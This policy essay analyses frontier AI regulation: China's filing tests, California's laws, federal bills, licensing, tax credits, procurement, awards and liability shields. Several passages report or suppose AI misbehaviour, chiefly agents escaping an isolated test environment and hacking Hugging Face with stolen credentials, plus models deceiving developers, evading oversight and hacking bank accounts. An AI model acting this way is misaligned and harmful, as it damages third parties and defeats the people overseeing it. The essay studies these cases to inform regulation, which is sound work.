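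The tests have numerical pass marks. Under a technical standard from 2024, which a national standard built on in 2025, the company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. It draws 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The company's staff also inspect at least 4,000 items from its training data by hand, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable.

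The regulator counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them from that year. Products that only call a model already on file go through a lighter local registration, and 105 were registered this way.

So a government can vet about 20 services a month before launch. But most of the 31 risks concern the text a model produces, such as forbidden political content, discrimination and infringement of rights. Reviewers can mark a sample of answers quickly, but the results show little about whether a model could break into a power grid or escape its developer's control. Testing for those abilities takes far more expert work. The Chinese figures are therefore weak evidence that a regulator could vet frontier models for catastrophic risk at the same pace.

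### Models that stay inside the company

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. One of the models involved had not been released, so no rule on public release would have applied to it.

The state laws cover some of this, because a large developer's framework has to address internal use, including the risk that a model evades its oversight. But a company's lawyers could reasonably advise that it need not report such an event as an incident. No one has reported injuries at Hugging Face or damage close to $1 billion, so the event could qualify only under the category for models that deceive their developer. That category has an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, which might not apply because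 OpenAI was testing for hacking. Even then, the state would have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Other rules have the same gap. The EU's Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although signatories of the code accept some duties before that point. China's measures exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public. Even the kill-switch bill, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside such a test, with an unreleased model.

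California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack in November under older and broader laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, and calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), so it would take 400 violations to reach SB 53's maximum for one. The other remedies matter more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and to make it give up profits from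 the practices at issue.

Newsom's panel has proposed a statute that would close much of the gap. Wiblin says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one, in most cases within two days. The state would set minimum safety standards to replace the companies' own. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the share of computing power that a company gives to AI systems doing AI research. None of this is law, and a bill passed in 2027 would by default not take effect until January 2028.

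### Precise rules or broad principles

Bonta's suit shows how a broad principle may cover something legislators didn't have in mind, in this case AI agents under California's nuisance law. A detailed statute from 2025, by contrast, is hard to apply to an incident that happened within a year of its enactment.

A precise rule fixes the required conduct in advance, such as reporting within 72 hours or publishing before release. A company knows whether it has complied, and a regulator can prove a breach by checking dates. A principle, such as a duty to take reasonable care, can cover dangers nobody foresaw and is harder to evade on a technicality, but the parties may learn what it required only after years in court. Precise rules help deter violations by making breaches easier to prove, while broad principles help by making more kinds of conduct a breach.

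The Senate is again considering broad duties for AI companies. In September 2026, negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on these companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The weakness of a broad duty is that someone still has to define what it requires. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes this point about a proposed federal framework that relies on liability for severe harms as its backstop. The proposal states liability as a single principle, and the rest of the framework has force only if someone turns that principle into a workable standard.

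Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, warns of the opposite error. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Freedman argues that detailed rules that are never updated will fail because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation. Freedman would rely on competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. But verifiers also need a standard to check against, so this proposal moves the difficulty without removing it.

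California's current law sets detailed procedures but almost no substantive standards. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents this as deliberate, with structured transparency coming first and supplying the evidence for later regulation. A coalition letter to the Senate, published in September by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), instead calls for binding standards set by the government, arguing that AI companies have repeatedly broken the public's trust.

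The European arrangement looks like the best available compromise. The statute imposes a broad duty to reduce systemic risk, which covers dangers that nobody has listed, and the code of practice supplies detail that experts can revise without new legislation. Deadlines, filings and access for inspectors should be covered by precise rules from the start, because regulators have little to learn about them. Pass marks for dangerous capabilities can wait until the tests are good enough to justify a number, provided that someone other than the developer sets them.

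### Three bills in Congress

The three main federal proposals of late 2026 differ on this point. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force.

The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, is closest to the state template. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, lists its main duties for companies that train frontier models: publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification organisations. Under the July version, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), an under secretary of commerce would license those organisations, and the secretary could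 suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill grew out of an earlier draft that, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, didn't require actual harm in its definition of a critical safety incident. That definition would fit an event like the Hugging Face attack better than California's, though the draft left out deception by a model.

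Trahan outlined a revision on 19 November that would make the bill a minimum standard for state law instead of a maximum. Hashim and colleagues note that the revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could step in when a catastrophe was near, but until then the developer would still be judged against its own plan.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. The government would therefore not have to show that danger was imminent.

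The SAFE AI Act works mainly through supervision while a model is being built and used. It exists only as an outline from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues describe more unusual measures, which would place government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Of the three, this bill seems best suited to the problem of internal models, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

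None of these bills is likely to become law soon. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so any of these bills would need either the president's signature or a good many Republican votes.

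### The case against licensing

Licensing makes enforcement easier because selling a model without a licence is itself proof of a breach, whereas officials enforcing the state laws have to discover a breach and prove it. The idea has also had support within the industry. OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 include risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, and authority for the government to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

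Critics' first objection to licensing concerns its scope. A legislature has to decide which models need a licence, and computing power is a poor guide to danger. It also has to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill under which the National Security Agency would review covered models before their first release and after every substantial modification. Each review would take 30 days and could be extended by another 30. A developer that made a substantial change every two months could therefore have some version of its model under review almost continuously.

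Supporters can reply that the scheme would affect very few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, with so few, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. The NSA review would also look only for specific abilities, such as serious cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. But the institute warns that such a requirement would work only to the extent that the agency can keep up with assessments. The NSA bill would let a developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from an idle regulator, but it would also let them go ahead without approval if the regulator were understaffed. If the bill instead made developers wait for a decision, a staff shortage would block them from going ahead.

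Concentrated power, both commercial and political, is a more serious worry. A licence with high fixed costs favours companies that can already afford lawyers and evaluators, so the labs that ask for licensing may also be seeking protection from competitors. Revenue and computing thresholds reduce this problem but exempt some dangerous small developers. Licensing also gives officials political power, because an official who can refuse a licence can favour friends, punish critics or ask for changes unrelated to safety. The danger grows with the reach of the scheme. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) describes the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence, which would require authorisation to develop as well as distribute advanced models, under a new cabinet department and with prison terms of up to 20 years.

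Defenders of licensing reply that a handful of executives already hold this power and aren't accountable for it to anyone outside their companies. They are right, but a government wouldn't necessarily use the power better. Published criteria, written reasons for a refusal and a quick appeal to a court would make the power harder to abuse. Even people who want strict rules should be suspicious of a bill that lacks these safeguards.

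American free-speech law may be the hardest obstacle to licensing. Courts are deeply suspicious of any rule that forbids publication without official permission. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel in California ruled against a licensing scheme for the export of encryption source code, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A developer that publishes its model's weights could argue that the weights are code too. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that the government may have good reasons to regulate what code does when it runs. That reasoning favours a licence that depends on whether a model can break into networks or help to make a pathogen over one that depends on the opinions in its output, as China's does.

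In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, and it placed the burden of proof on the censor. A 60-day limit on government review would help meet the requirement for a quick decision. The Californian plan would make companies prove their compliance, which could conflict with *Freedman* if a court treated a model as speech. Wiblin expects the plan to face free-speech claims, as well as claims that California is regulating beyond its borders and that emergency shutdowns deny companies due process.

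Disclosure laws carry some of the same legal risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not force social-media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. An AI developer could try that argument against a compulsory safety framework, but it would be weaker because a description of how a company tests for weapons risks is much closer to ordinary product-safety information than a policy on controversial speech.

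## Paying for safety: tax credits, government purchasing and awards

A government that can't get a binding law through its legislature can still reward developers for taking more care. It can cut their taxes, favour them when it buys AI systems, or honour them in public. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, gives these rewards a common name and argues that the United States should start with them. Arbel hopes that fairly small payments will lead American developers to compete to be the safest.

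### A credit for safety research

A tax credit directly reduces the tax a company owes. In March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposed a 25% credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more on such research than it did the year before, publish the findings and maintain a public safety policy. Eight kinds of research would count, including protection against attackers, data privacy and human-AI collaboration. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the program, which would expire after ten years.

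Only the safety policy has much to do with deployment, and California already requires large developers to publish something similar. Otherwise the credit pays for spending, so a developer could do a lot of good research and still release a dangerous model.

Basing the credit on the increase over the previous year's spending is a problem because a developer that makes a lasting increase is rewarded only once. For example, if a developer raises its annual safety spending from $100 million to $140 million, a 25% credit on the $40 million increase pays $10 million. If it then keeps spending $140 million a year, the next credit is zero, even though it is still spending 40% more than when it started.

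The proposal's formula doesn't avoid this problem. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* illustrates the formula with a fictional developer that spends $40 million and receives 25% of the whole sum. The example doesn't include the previous year's spending, so an increase in spending may be only a condition for getting the credit, rather than the amount the IRS would use to calculate it. On either reading, a developer whose spending stays flat gets no credit. The table compares both readings with a credit on all spending above a fixed base of $100 million.

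| Safety spending | Credit on the increase | Credit on the whole, if spending rose | Credit above a fixed base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: $140 million, up from $100 million | $10 million | $35 million | $10 million |
| Year 2: $140 million | Zero | Zero | $10 million |
| Year 3: $141 million | $0.25 million | $35.25 million | $10.25 million |

If the credit covers the whole sum, the developer collects $35.25 million in the third year for spending an extra $1 million. A sensible finance department would raise the safety budget slightly every year and avoid any large increase that would be hard to exceed later.

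A credit on the annual increase in research spending barely rewards growth. An extra dollar of research earns 25 cents this year but raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which costs the developer 25 cents next year if its spending is still growing. With a discount rate of 10%, the net gain is about 2 cents. The developer would do better to alternate between spending $180 million and $100 million a year, which would average the same $140 million and earn a $20 million credit every second year. It might manage this just by changing when it pays for computing power.

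Congress made a similar mistake with its general research credit of 1981, which paid 25% of spending above a company's average for the previous three years. *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s* cites an estimate that the credit's real incentive for additional research averaged only 1.3% in its first year. In 1989 the GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended a fixed base that would rise with the economy. Later rules in the U.S. Code (2018) tie the base to a company's gross receipts instead of its past research. A safety credit could do the same, so that it keeps paying a developer whose safety budget grows faster than its sales.

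Haykel describes the fictional developer's $10 million as a "tax-exempt portion" of its income, which would be worth less than a $10 million credit. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, exempting $10 million saves $2.1 million, so the subsidy would be about 5% of the developer's spending rather than 25%. A company that makes a loss owes no income tax, so an ordinary credit gives it nothing that year. Haykel suggests letting such developers take the credit in cash or sell it.

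### Paying for research that would happen anyway

The credit pays only for research spending above a base amount. The Congressional Research Service's *The Research and Experimentation Tax Credit* explains that this rule is meant to avoid rewarding companies for research they would have done anyway. The rule matters a lot for frontier developers, which are rich and already employ safety researchers.

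Past research credits have often paid for work that companies would have done anyway. GAO's *Tax Policy and Administration* found that the American credit cost $7 billion in revenue between 1981 and 1985 and stimulated between $1 billion and $2.5 billion of additional research, or 14 to 36 cents per dollar of lost revenue. The GAO added that the research might benefit society by much more than it cost. Australia introduced an unusually generous tax concession in 1985. *The effects on clinical trial activity of direct funding and taxation policy* reports a later evaluation, which found that every $10 million of expenditure induced companies to invest another $1.67 million, a figure considered high.

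Arbel replies that the money would solve a problem with how developers allocate resources, not a shortage of funds. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control very powerful AI. Arbel reports that the team got 1% or 2%, and OpenAI disbanded it within a year. A tax credit could help a research director argue for the next batch of chips.

A tax credit for safety research probably wouldn't help very much. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety*, estimate that AI labs spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. The GAO assumed that a 1% fall in the cost of research raises spending on it by 0.2% to 0.5%. On that assumption, if a lab spends $100 million on safety and $5 billion on capability, a credit that actually cut the cost of safety research by 25% would add between $5 million and $12.5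 million to its safety spending. The lab would still spend at least 44 times as much on capability as on safety. AI labs may respond more strongly than the companies of the 1980s did, but they would have to respond very strongly to close such a gap.

The tax authority would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, so progress in capability can be mistaken for progress in safety. But he thinks labs would be irrational to divert modest safety subsidies to capability research, because they already have strong reasons to invest in capability and would risk their reputations.

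This reply doesn't account for relabeling. Without diverting any money, a developer could relabel $40 million of existing product work as "human-AI collaboration" and earn $10 million under a credit on the increase in safety spending. Tax inspectors would struggle to spot this. The IRS questioned the general research credit at 79% of the corporations it audited, according to the GAO, and many of its agents found the definition of qualifying research unclear. A safety credit would need a narrower definition in a more technical field. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) also lists measurement among the pitfalls of using taxes to reduce AI harms, and concludes that each tax measure has to fit a specific harm.

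Publication lets outsiders check the work and spreads the benefit, but it also gives a developer's findings to its rivals. Arbel suggests compensating developers with patents on their safety inventions, which they would have to license to everyone at modest royalties.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would also take tax benefits back from unsafe developers. The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed an earlier draft of the proposal, describes tax surcharges on developers that cause foreseeable harm, with the revenue going to independent safety research. These additions would make the scheme more effective because developers that cheat would have more to lose, but they would also turn part of it into a penalty, which is harder to pass in Congress.

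### What happened with orphan drugs

Arbel models the credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encourages companies to develop drugs for diseases too rare to be profitable. The Act offered a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials, seven years of exclusive sales, research grants and help from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases* (Alonso Ruiz, Large and colleagues, 2023).

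*Orphans in the Market* recounts that most pharmaceutical companies at first remained reluctant to invest in orphan drugs, and that the Reagan administration left the grants without a budget in 1983 and 1984. Congress then made the terms more generous. By 2016 the FDA had approved 451 orphan drugs, according to the trade outlet RAPS, although most of the roughly 7,000 rare diseases still had no approved treatment.

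It is uncertain how much of this was due to the tax credit. Alonso Ruiz and colleagues point out that other laws, publicly funded science and patient groups also contributed. Global Genes' *New White Paper from BIO, NORD, and EY Finds Orphan Drug Tax* reports an estimate that companies would have developed a third fewer orphan drugs without the credit. The estimate came from a white paper by a patients' organisation, the consultancy EY and the biotechnology industry's association, and the industry had an obvious interest in that answer.

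The best evidence in the review by Alonso Ruiz and colleagues is more mixed. One study found that the tax incentives increased the flow of new clinical trials for established rare diseases by 69% on average, but they worked mainly for the more common of these diseases and did little for drugs with very few potential buyers. An AI safety credit could easily have a similar effect. Developers would claim it for research that customers also value, such as stopping a chatbot from inventing facts, and neglect work on keeping control of models that nobody outside the company uses.

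Companies also learned to exploit the Act. At first they had to show that a drug would not pay for itself. A 1984 amendment let a drug qualify if it treated a disease affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans, and some researchers suspect that the industry wanted this change to keep its finances private. A company could then divide a common disease into several rare ones, or collect approvals for one rare disease after another. Seven drugs gained at least twenty years of exclusive sales this way. Critics also blame the exclusivity for high prices.

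The credit's success made it expensive. RAPS reports a Treasury projection that its annual cost would rise from $2.3 billion in 2017 to more than $15 billion in 2027. *Senate, House Agree to Cut Orphan Drug Research Credit in Half* (Brennan, 2017) reports that Congress agreed in December 2017 to halve the rate to 25%. Even the prospect of changes may discourage companies. Alonso Ruiz and colleagues note that fewer drugs entered the scheme in the 1990s when Congress was considering amendments that could have altered the incentives.

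A bigger problem with the comparison to AI is that no American agency judges whether an AI model is safe and effective. The Orphan Drug Act adds a reward to a system of compulsory approval. A company can't sell an orphan drug until the FDA has judged it safe and effective, so the public eventually learns whether the subsidised research produced something that works.

### A discount for buyers

Arbel also proposes rewarding customers through an "AI Safety Usage Credit", which would cut taxes for businesses and individuals that subscribe to AI services with a safety certificate. Arbel gives the example of 10% per token, the small unit of text that developers charge for. At that rate, a company that spends $1 million a year on a certified model would save $100,000. Narotzki says certification could be based on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the international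 standards body ISO.

The advantage of this design is that it extends to foreign developers. Arbel argues that American tax credits for efficient appliances and vehicles led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products, and that foreign AI developers who wanted American customers would have the same reason to seek a certificate.

The discount could also be far larger than the cost of complying. The hypothetical developer with $20 billion in turnover stood to gain $50 million by skipping an audit. If all its customers claimed the 10% credit, they would receive $2 billion a year, and the developer could take much of that by raising its prices. Once all its rivals were certified too, the credit would give no developer an advantage, but the Treasury would still be paying for it. The cost would grow with the use of AI, as the cost of the orphan drug credit grew with the number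 of drugs.

Arbel wants the AI certificate to cover resistance to "deceptive alignment", meaning that a model behaves well to hide different aims. But no instrument can measure this the way a meter measures a refrigerator's electricity use. He would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. Developers may update a model several times between revisions, so the scheme would need a rule for when a certificate lapses. A discount also wouldn't affect models that developers keep for internal use or give away, because nobody buys them.

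### Safety as a condition of a government contract

A purchasing condition works through ordinary contract law. An agency buying an AI system states in its call for bids that suppliers must have, for example, an independent audit. Bidders submit the audit report or certify that they comply, and the agency rejects those that don't. If the winner later breaks the condition, the agency can withhold payment or end the contract. A company that knowingly lies to get paid may owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act.

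Under Arbel's softer proposal, developers that show leadership in safety would join an "AI Safety Charter" and get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory procedures and access to government data for safety research. Despite the purchasing priority, an agency could still choose an unsafe supplier that was cheaper or better in other ways.

A contract is worth the profit it brings the developer. A $200 million federal contract with a 20% profit margin is worth $40 million, which isn't enough to make the hypothetical developer give up its $50 million gain. A 30% margin would be enough, since the profit would be $60 million. The condition costs the government little if it was going to buy the system anyway, although it may have to pay more if fewer companies bid.

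A purchasing condition doesn't affect developers that don't want government business, which could include a company that sells only to consumers, a foreign developer, or a group that publishes its model for anyone to download. If the condition covers only the product sold to the agency, a supplier could also test that version carefully and release a riskier one to everyone else. To prevent this, the contract would have to cover all the developer's frontier models, including those it uses internally.

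The agency also needs a way to tell who deserves the preference. US Executive Order 14409 designates some organisations as trusted partners, but the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that the title has no established criteria. It suggests that NIST publish criteria and that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors.

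A government may also use its buying power for purposes other than safety. Arbel cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as proof that federal purchasing matters even to leading labs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they could lose government contracts by insisting on safeguards.

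### Awards and public rankings

Public honours are the cheapest reward. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for safety research, awarded to perhaps three organisations a year on condition that they publish some of their practices. An independent body would also keep a public ranking of which labs solve recognised safety problems first. Labs need prestige to recruit researchers, who already compete for it.

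Arbel supports this with two American programmes, but the figures for both are much weaker evidence than they look. The Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, created in 1987 for well-run organisations, carries no prize money. A study for NIST put its benefits at 820 times its costs. The Voluntary Protection Programs of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) recognise workplaces with exemplary safety systems. Arbel reports that these workplaces have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages.

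The Baldrige figure of 820 to 1 comes from *Economic Evaluation of the Baldrige Performance Excellence Program* (Link and Scott, 2011). The programme invited 273 organisations that had applied for the award to take a survey, and 45 replied. They estimated what they would have spent to become equally well run without the programme, and how much value they and their customers would have lost, but not any effect on accidents. Organisations that thought the award had been a waste of time had little reason to answer. The ratio was 351 to 1 for the respondents alone and 820 to 1 when the benefits were extended to all the applicants. Counting only the costs the applicants avoided, it falls to 3 to 1.

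Self-selection is even plainer in OSHA's figure. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) explains that a workplace needs a low injury rate to join. Comparing members with the industry average therefore mostly shows that OSHA admitted safe workplaces. OSHA had never compared members with similar workplaces outside the programme.

The GAO also found that in 35% of the sampled workplaces with usable data, the injury rate the employer reported differed from the one OSHA noted on its visits. Some workers said that managers pressed them not to report injuries. Of the 30 members the GAO looked at where workers had died, 17 had stayed in the programme until their next scheduled review, including one with three fatal accidents. Another kept its top rating despite seven serious violations connected with a death. Meanwhile, OSHA was setting its regional offices targets for recruiting new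 members.

These employers kept their prestige with inaccurate figures and lax reviews, although Arbel argues that nobody can reliably fake prestige. Developers could also game an AI ranking by training models on the kinds of questions a public test contains. A ranking also puts one lab first even if every lab on it is unsafe.

OSHA rewarded members with a flag, a listing on its website and an exemption from routine inspections. The exemption made violations harder to detect. The simpler regulatory procedures in Arbel's charter could have the same effect.

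A better study suggests that recognition does some good. Ontario gives employers a badge and a rebate on their insurance premiums for completing safety courses and putting them into practice. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) matched 1,680 participating firms with similar firms that had never joined and compared changes in their injury rates. Excluding COVID-19 cases, participants had an estimated 9% to 11% fewer injuries that kept people off work than they would have had without the program. The reduction was 19% in manufacturing, but there was no clear effect in construction or health care.

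Matching can't rule out that the managers who joined were already more committed to safety. Even so, about 10% is a much better guide than 50% to what a recognition programme might achieve, though part of that 10% may be due to the rebate.

### Rewards when mandates are out of reach

Arbel's main argument for rewards is political. When he wrote in April 2026, the federal government saw AI as a race with China and resisted anything that might slow American companies. A senator can support a tax credit without having to defend a restriction. Arbel also argues that rewards leave every other option open, so even a modest benefit makes them worthwhile.

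Arbel also expects these incentives to improve later mandates. Nobody yet knows exactly what a law should require of a safe model. Credits and prizes could pay for the missing research, and certification would create tests, auditors and agreed practices that a legislature could adopt. Arbel cites Volvo as a precedent because it made three-point belts standard in 1959, nine years before American law required seat belts of any kind in new cars. Until AI mandates are passed, courts could treat the practices of certified developers as evidence of reasonable care.

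The political argument has since weakened somewhat. Illinois passed its audit law three months later, and by December Congress had three frontier AI bills before it. Rewards have also been hard to enact. Axios reported in March 2025 that Americans for Responsible Innovation was urging Republicans to put its tax credit into that year's budget bill, because Republicans had almost no interest in new regulation. The law Congress passed in July did not include the credit.

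That law did give AI companies a tax break for data-centre equipment, with no safety condition, and the AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Roll Back Federal Tax Incentives and Subsidies* calls for its repeal. A safety credit would face similar opposition from people who object to subsidising some of the world's richest companies, and from those who want to cut spending.

A government can enact a reward and later stop funding it. The Baldrige programme lost its federal funding at about the time of the study that estimated its benefit-to-cost ratio at 820 to 1. According to NIST's *Open Letter to the Baldrige Community*, it had no federal funding for six and a half years, until 2018. In December 2025 the government handed most of the programme's operations to two private organisations. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Transition of Baldrige Performance Excellence Program* links this transfer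 to the administration's efforts to reduce spending. Private donations can keep an award going, but they can't fund a tax credit worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Arbel's argument about preparation is stronger, because tests and trained assessors remain useful after a subsidy ends, and both licensing and compulsory audits would need them. A government with little money could begin with its own contracts, where it already has to judge what it is buying, and publish the criteria it uses. It would need to apply those criteria to every model a supplier runs and keep inspecting the suppliers that pass.

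## Legal protection and insurance as rewards

A government can also reward developers by making them harder to sue. This costs the treasury almost nothing, unlike a tax credit, but people injured by a protected developer's model lose some or all of their right to compensation. Insurers can reward developers that take more care by charging them lower premiums. Both rewards are valuable only to companies that expect to lose lawsuits.

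### What a developer risks in court today

Most of the risk comes from negligence law, which American state judges have built up case by case. It requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a developer owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have never used its products. The victim has to show that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm.

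No statute lists the precautions that count as reasonable, so courts look for outside evidence. If a company broke a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, a court will often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive proof of negligence. Ignoring the industry's own safety standards also counts heavily against a company. Complying with regulations carries less weight than violating them, because courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care.

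The state AI laws may therefore expose developers to more liability than the fines alone. Even where victims can't sue over a breach of an AI law, they could try to use the breach as evidence of negligence. Voluntary practices can have a similar effect. Once most labs test whether their models can help people make biological weapons, a lab that doesn't will have trouble justifying the omission to a jury.

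van der Merwe and colleagues describe three cases in which a developer could plausibly be liable already:

- During testing, a model writes a computer worm that escapes and damages machines around the world.
- A user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts.
- A company releases a model without proper safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a destructive worm.

The last case is the least certain. Courts tend to excuse a company if it couldn't have foreseen the misuse, but AI companies have warned about misuse so often that they would struggle to argue it was unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for entirely foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such lawsuits would be bad for society. States could easily reach different answers for AI.

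A developer might also face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, but they rarely extend it to new activities.

### Ball's proposal

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* sets out the best-known plan for trading legal protection for safety. Ball (2025) wrote it as a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that promotes independent verification. The scheme has five steps:

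1. A legislature empowers a government body to license private certifiers.
2. Each certifier publishes safety and security standards, which must demand more care than the law already does.
3. A developer chooses a certifier, or stays out of the scheme.
4. The certifier audits the developer, about once a year, and certifies the company as a whole instead of each model.
5. While the certificate lasts, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model can't sue the developer for it.

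Certifying the company makes sense because developers change their models almost weekly, so a certificate for one version would soon be out of date. It also lets the certifier look at models that the company uses only internally.

The liability shield covers less than the audit does. It protects a developer when a criminal uses its model to create a worm, but Ball expects the developer to remain liable for harm from its own use of its models, such as when a model breaks out of a test environment and starts defrauding people. The shield also doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It is less clear whether the shield would cover a model that hacks bank accounts when a customer asked only for money, since the customer didn't misuse the model. A statute would have to settle this, because harm by autonomous agents may become more common than deliberate misuse.

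Ball mainly argues that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. The victim of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, although a power company may have to pay if its badly maintained line starts a fire. Because every human act involves intelligence, Ball doubts that courts could find a sensible limit to the misuse a developer should have foreseen. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that about half the money awarded reaches the victims, compared with 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

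The comparison with telephones has two weaknesses. Ball acknowledges that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country, whereas certification would be optional. A phone company also has no practical way to stop a fraudster during a call, but a developer can train its model to refuse to design a pathogen. Developers therefore have much more control over misuse, which is a good reason to hold them responsible for some of it.

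The protection can still be valuable enough to attract developers. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone uses the hypothetical developer's model to cause $2 billion of damage, and a 40% chance that courts then make the developer pay. Full protection is worth

0.10 × 0.40 × $2 billion = $80 million a year

plus the legal fees it saves. If meeting the certifier's standard costs $50 million a year, the developer joins.

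### How California's bill lost its shield

California's SB 813, sponsored by Fathom, originally went much further than Ball's proposal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses a version from March 2025 in which the attorney general would choose private certifiers. If a certified model injured someone, the certificate would be a complete defence unless the defendant had acted intentionally. The defence would apply even if nobody had misused the model, and it would also protect businesses that used the model. The committee called this "near total immunity". In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer.

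Business groups and lawyers for injured consumers both opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to undefined terms such as "heightened care" and doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise. The consumers' lawyers argued that the legal shield was unnecessary because a careful company could already tell a court that it had met a good certifier's standard. Fathom told the committee that it was one of probably only a handful of organisations qualified to be certifiers.

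The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would presume that a certified developer had taken due care until it saw admissible evidence to the contrary. This gave developers very little extra protection, since a victim suing for negligence has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway.

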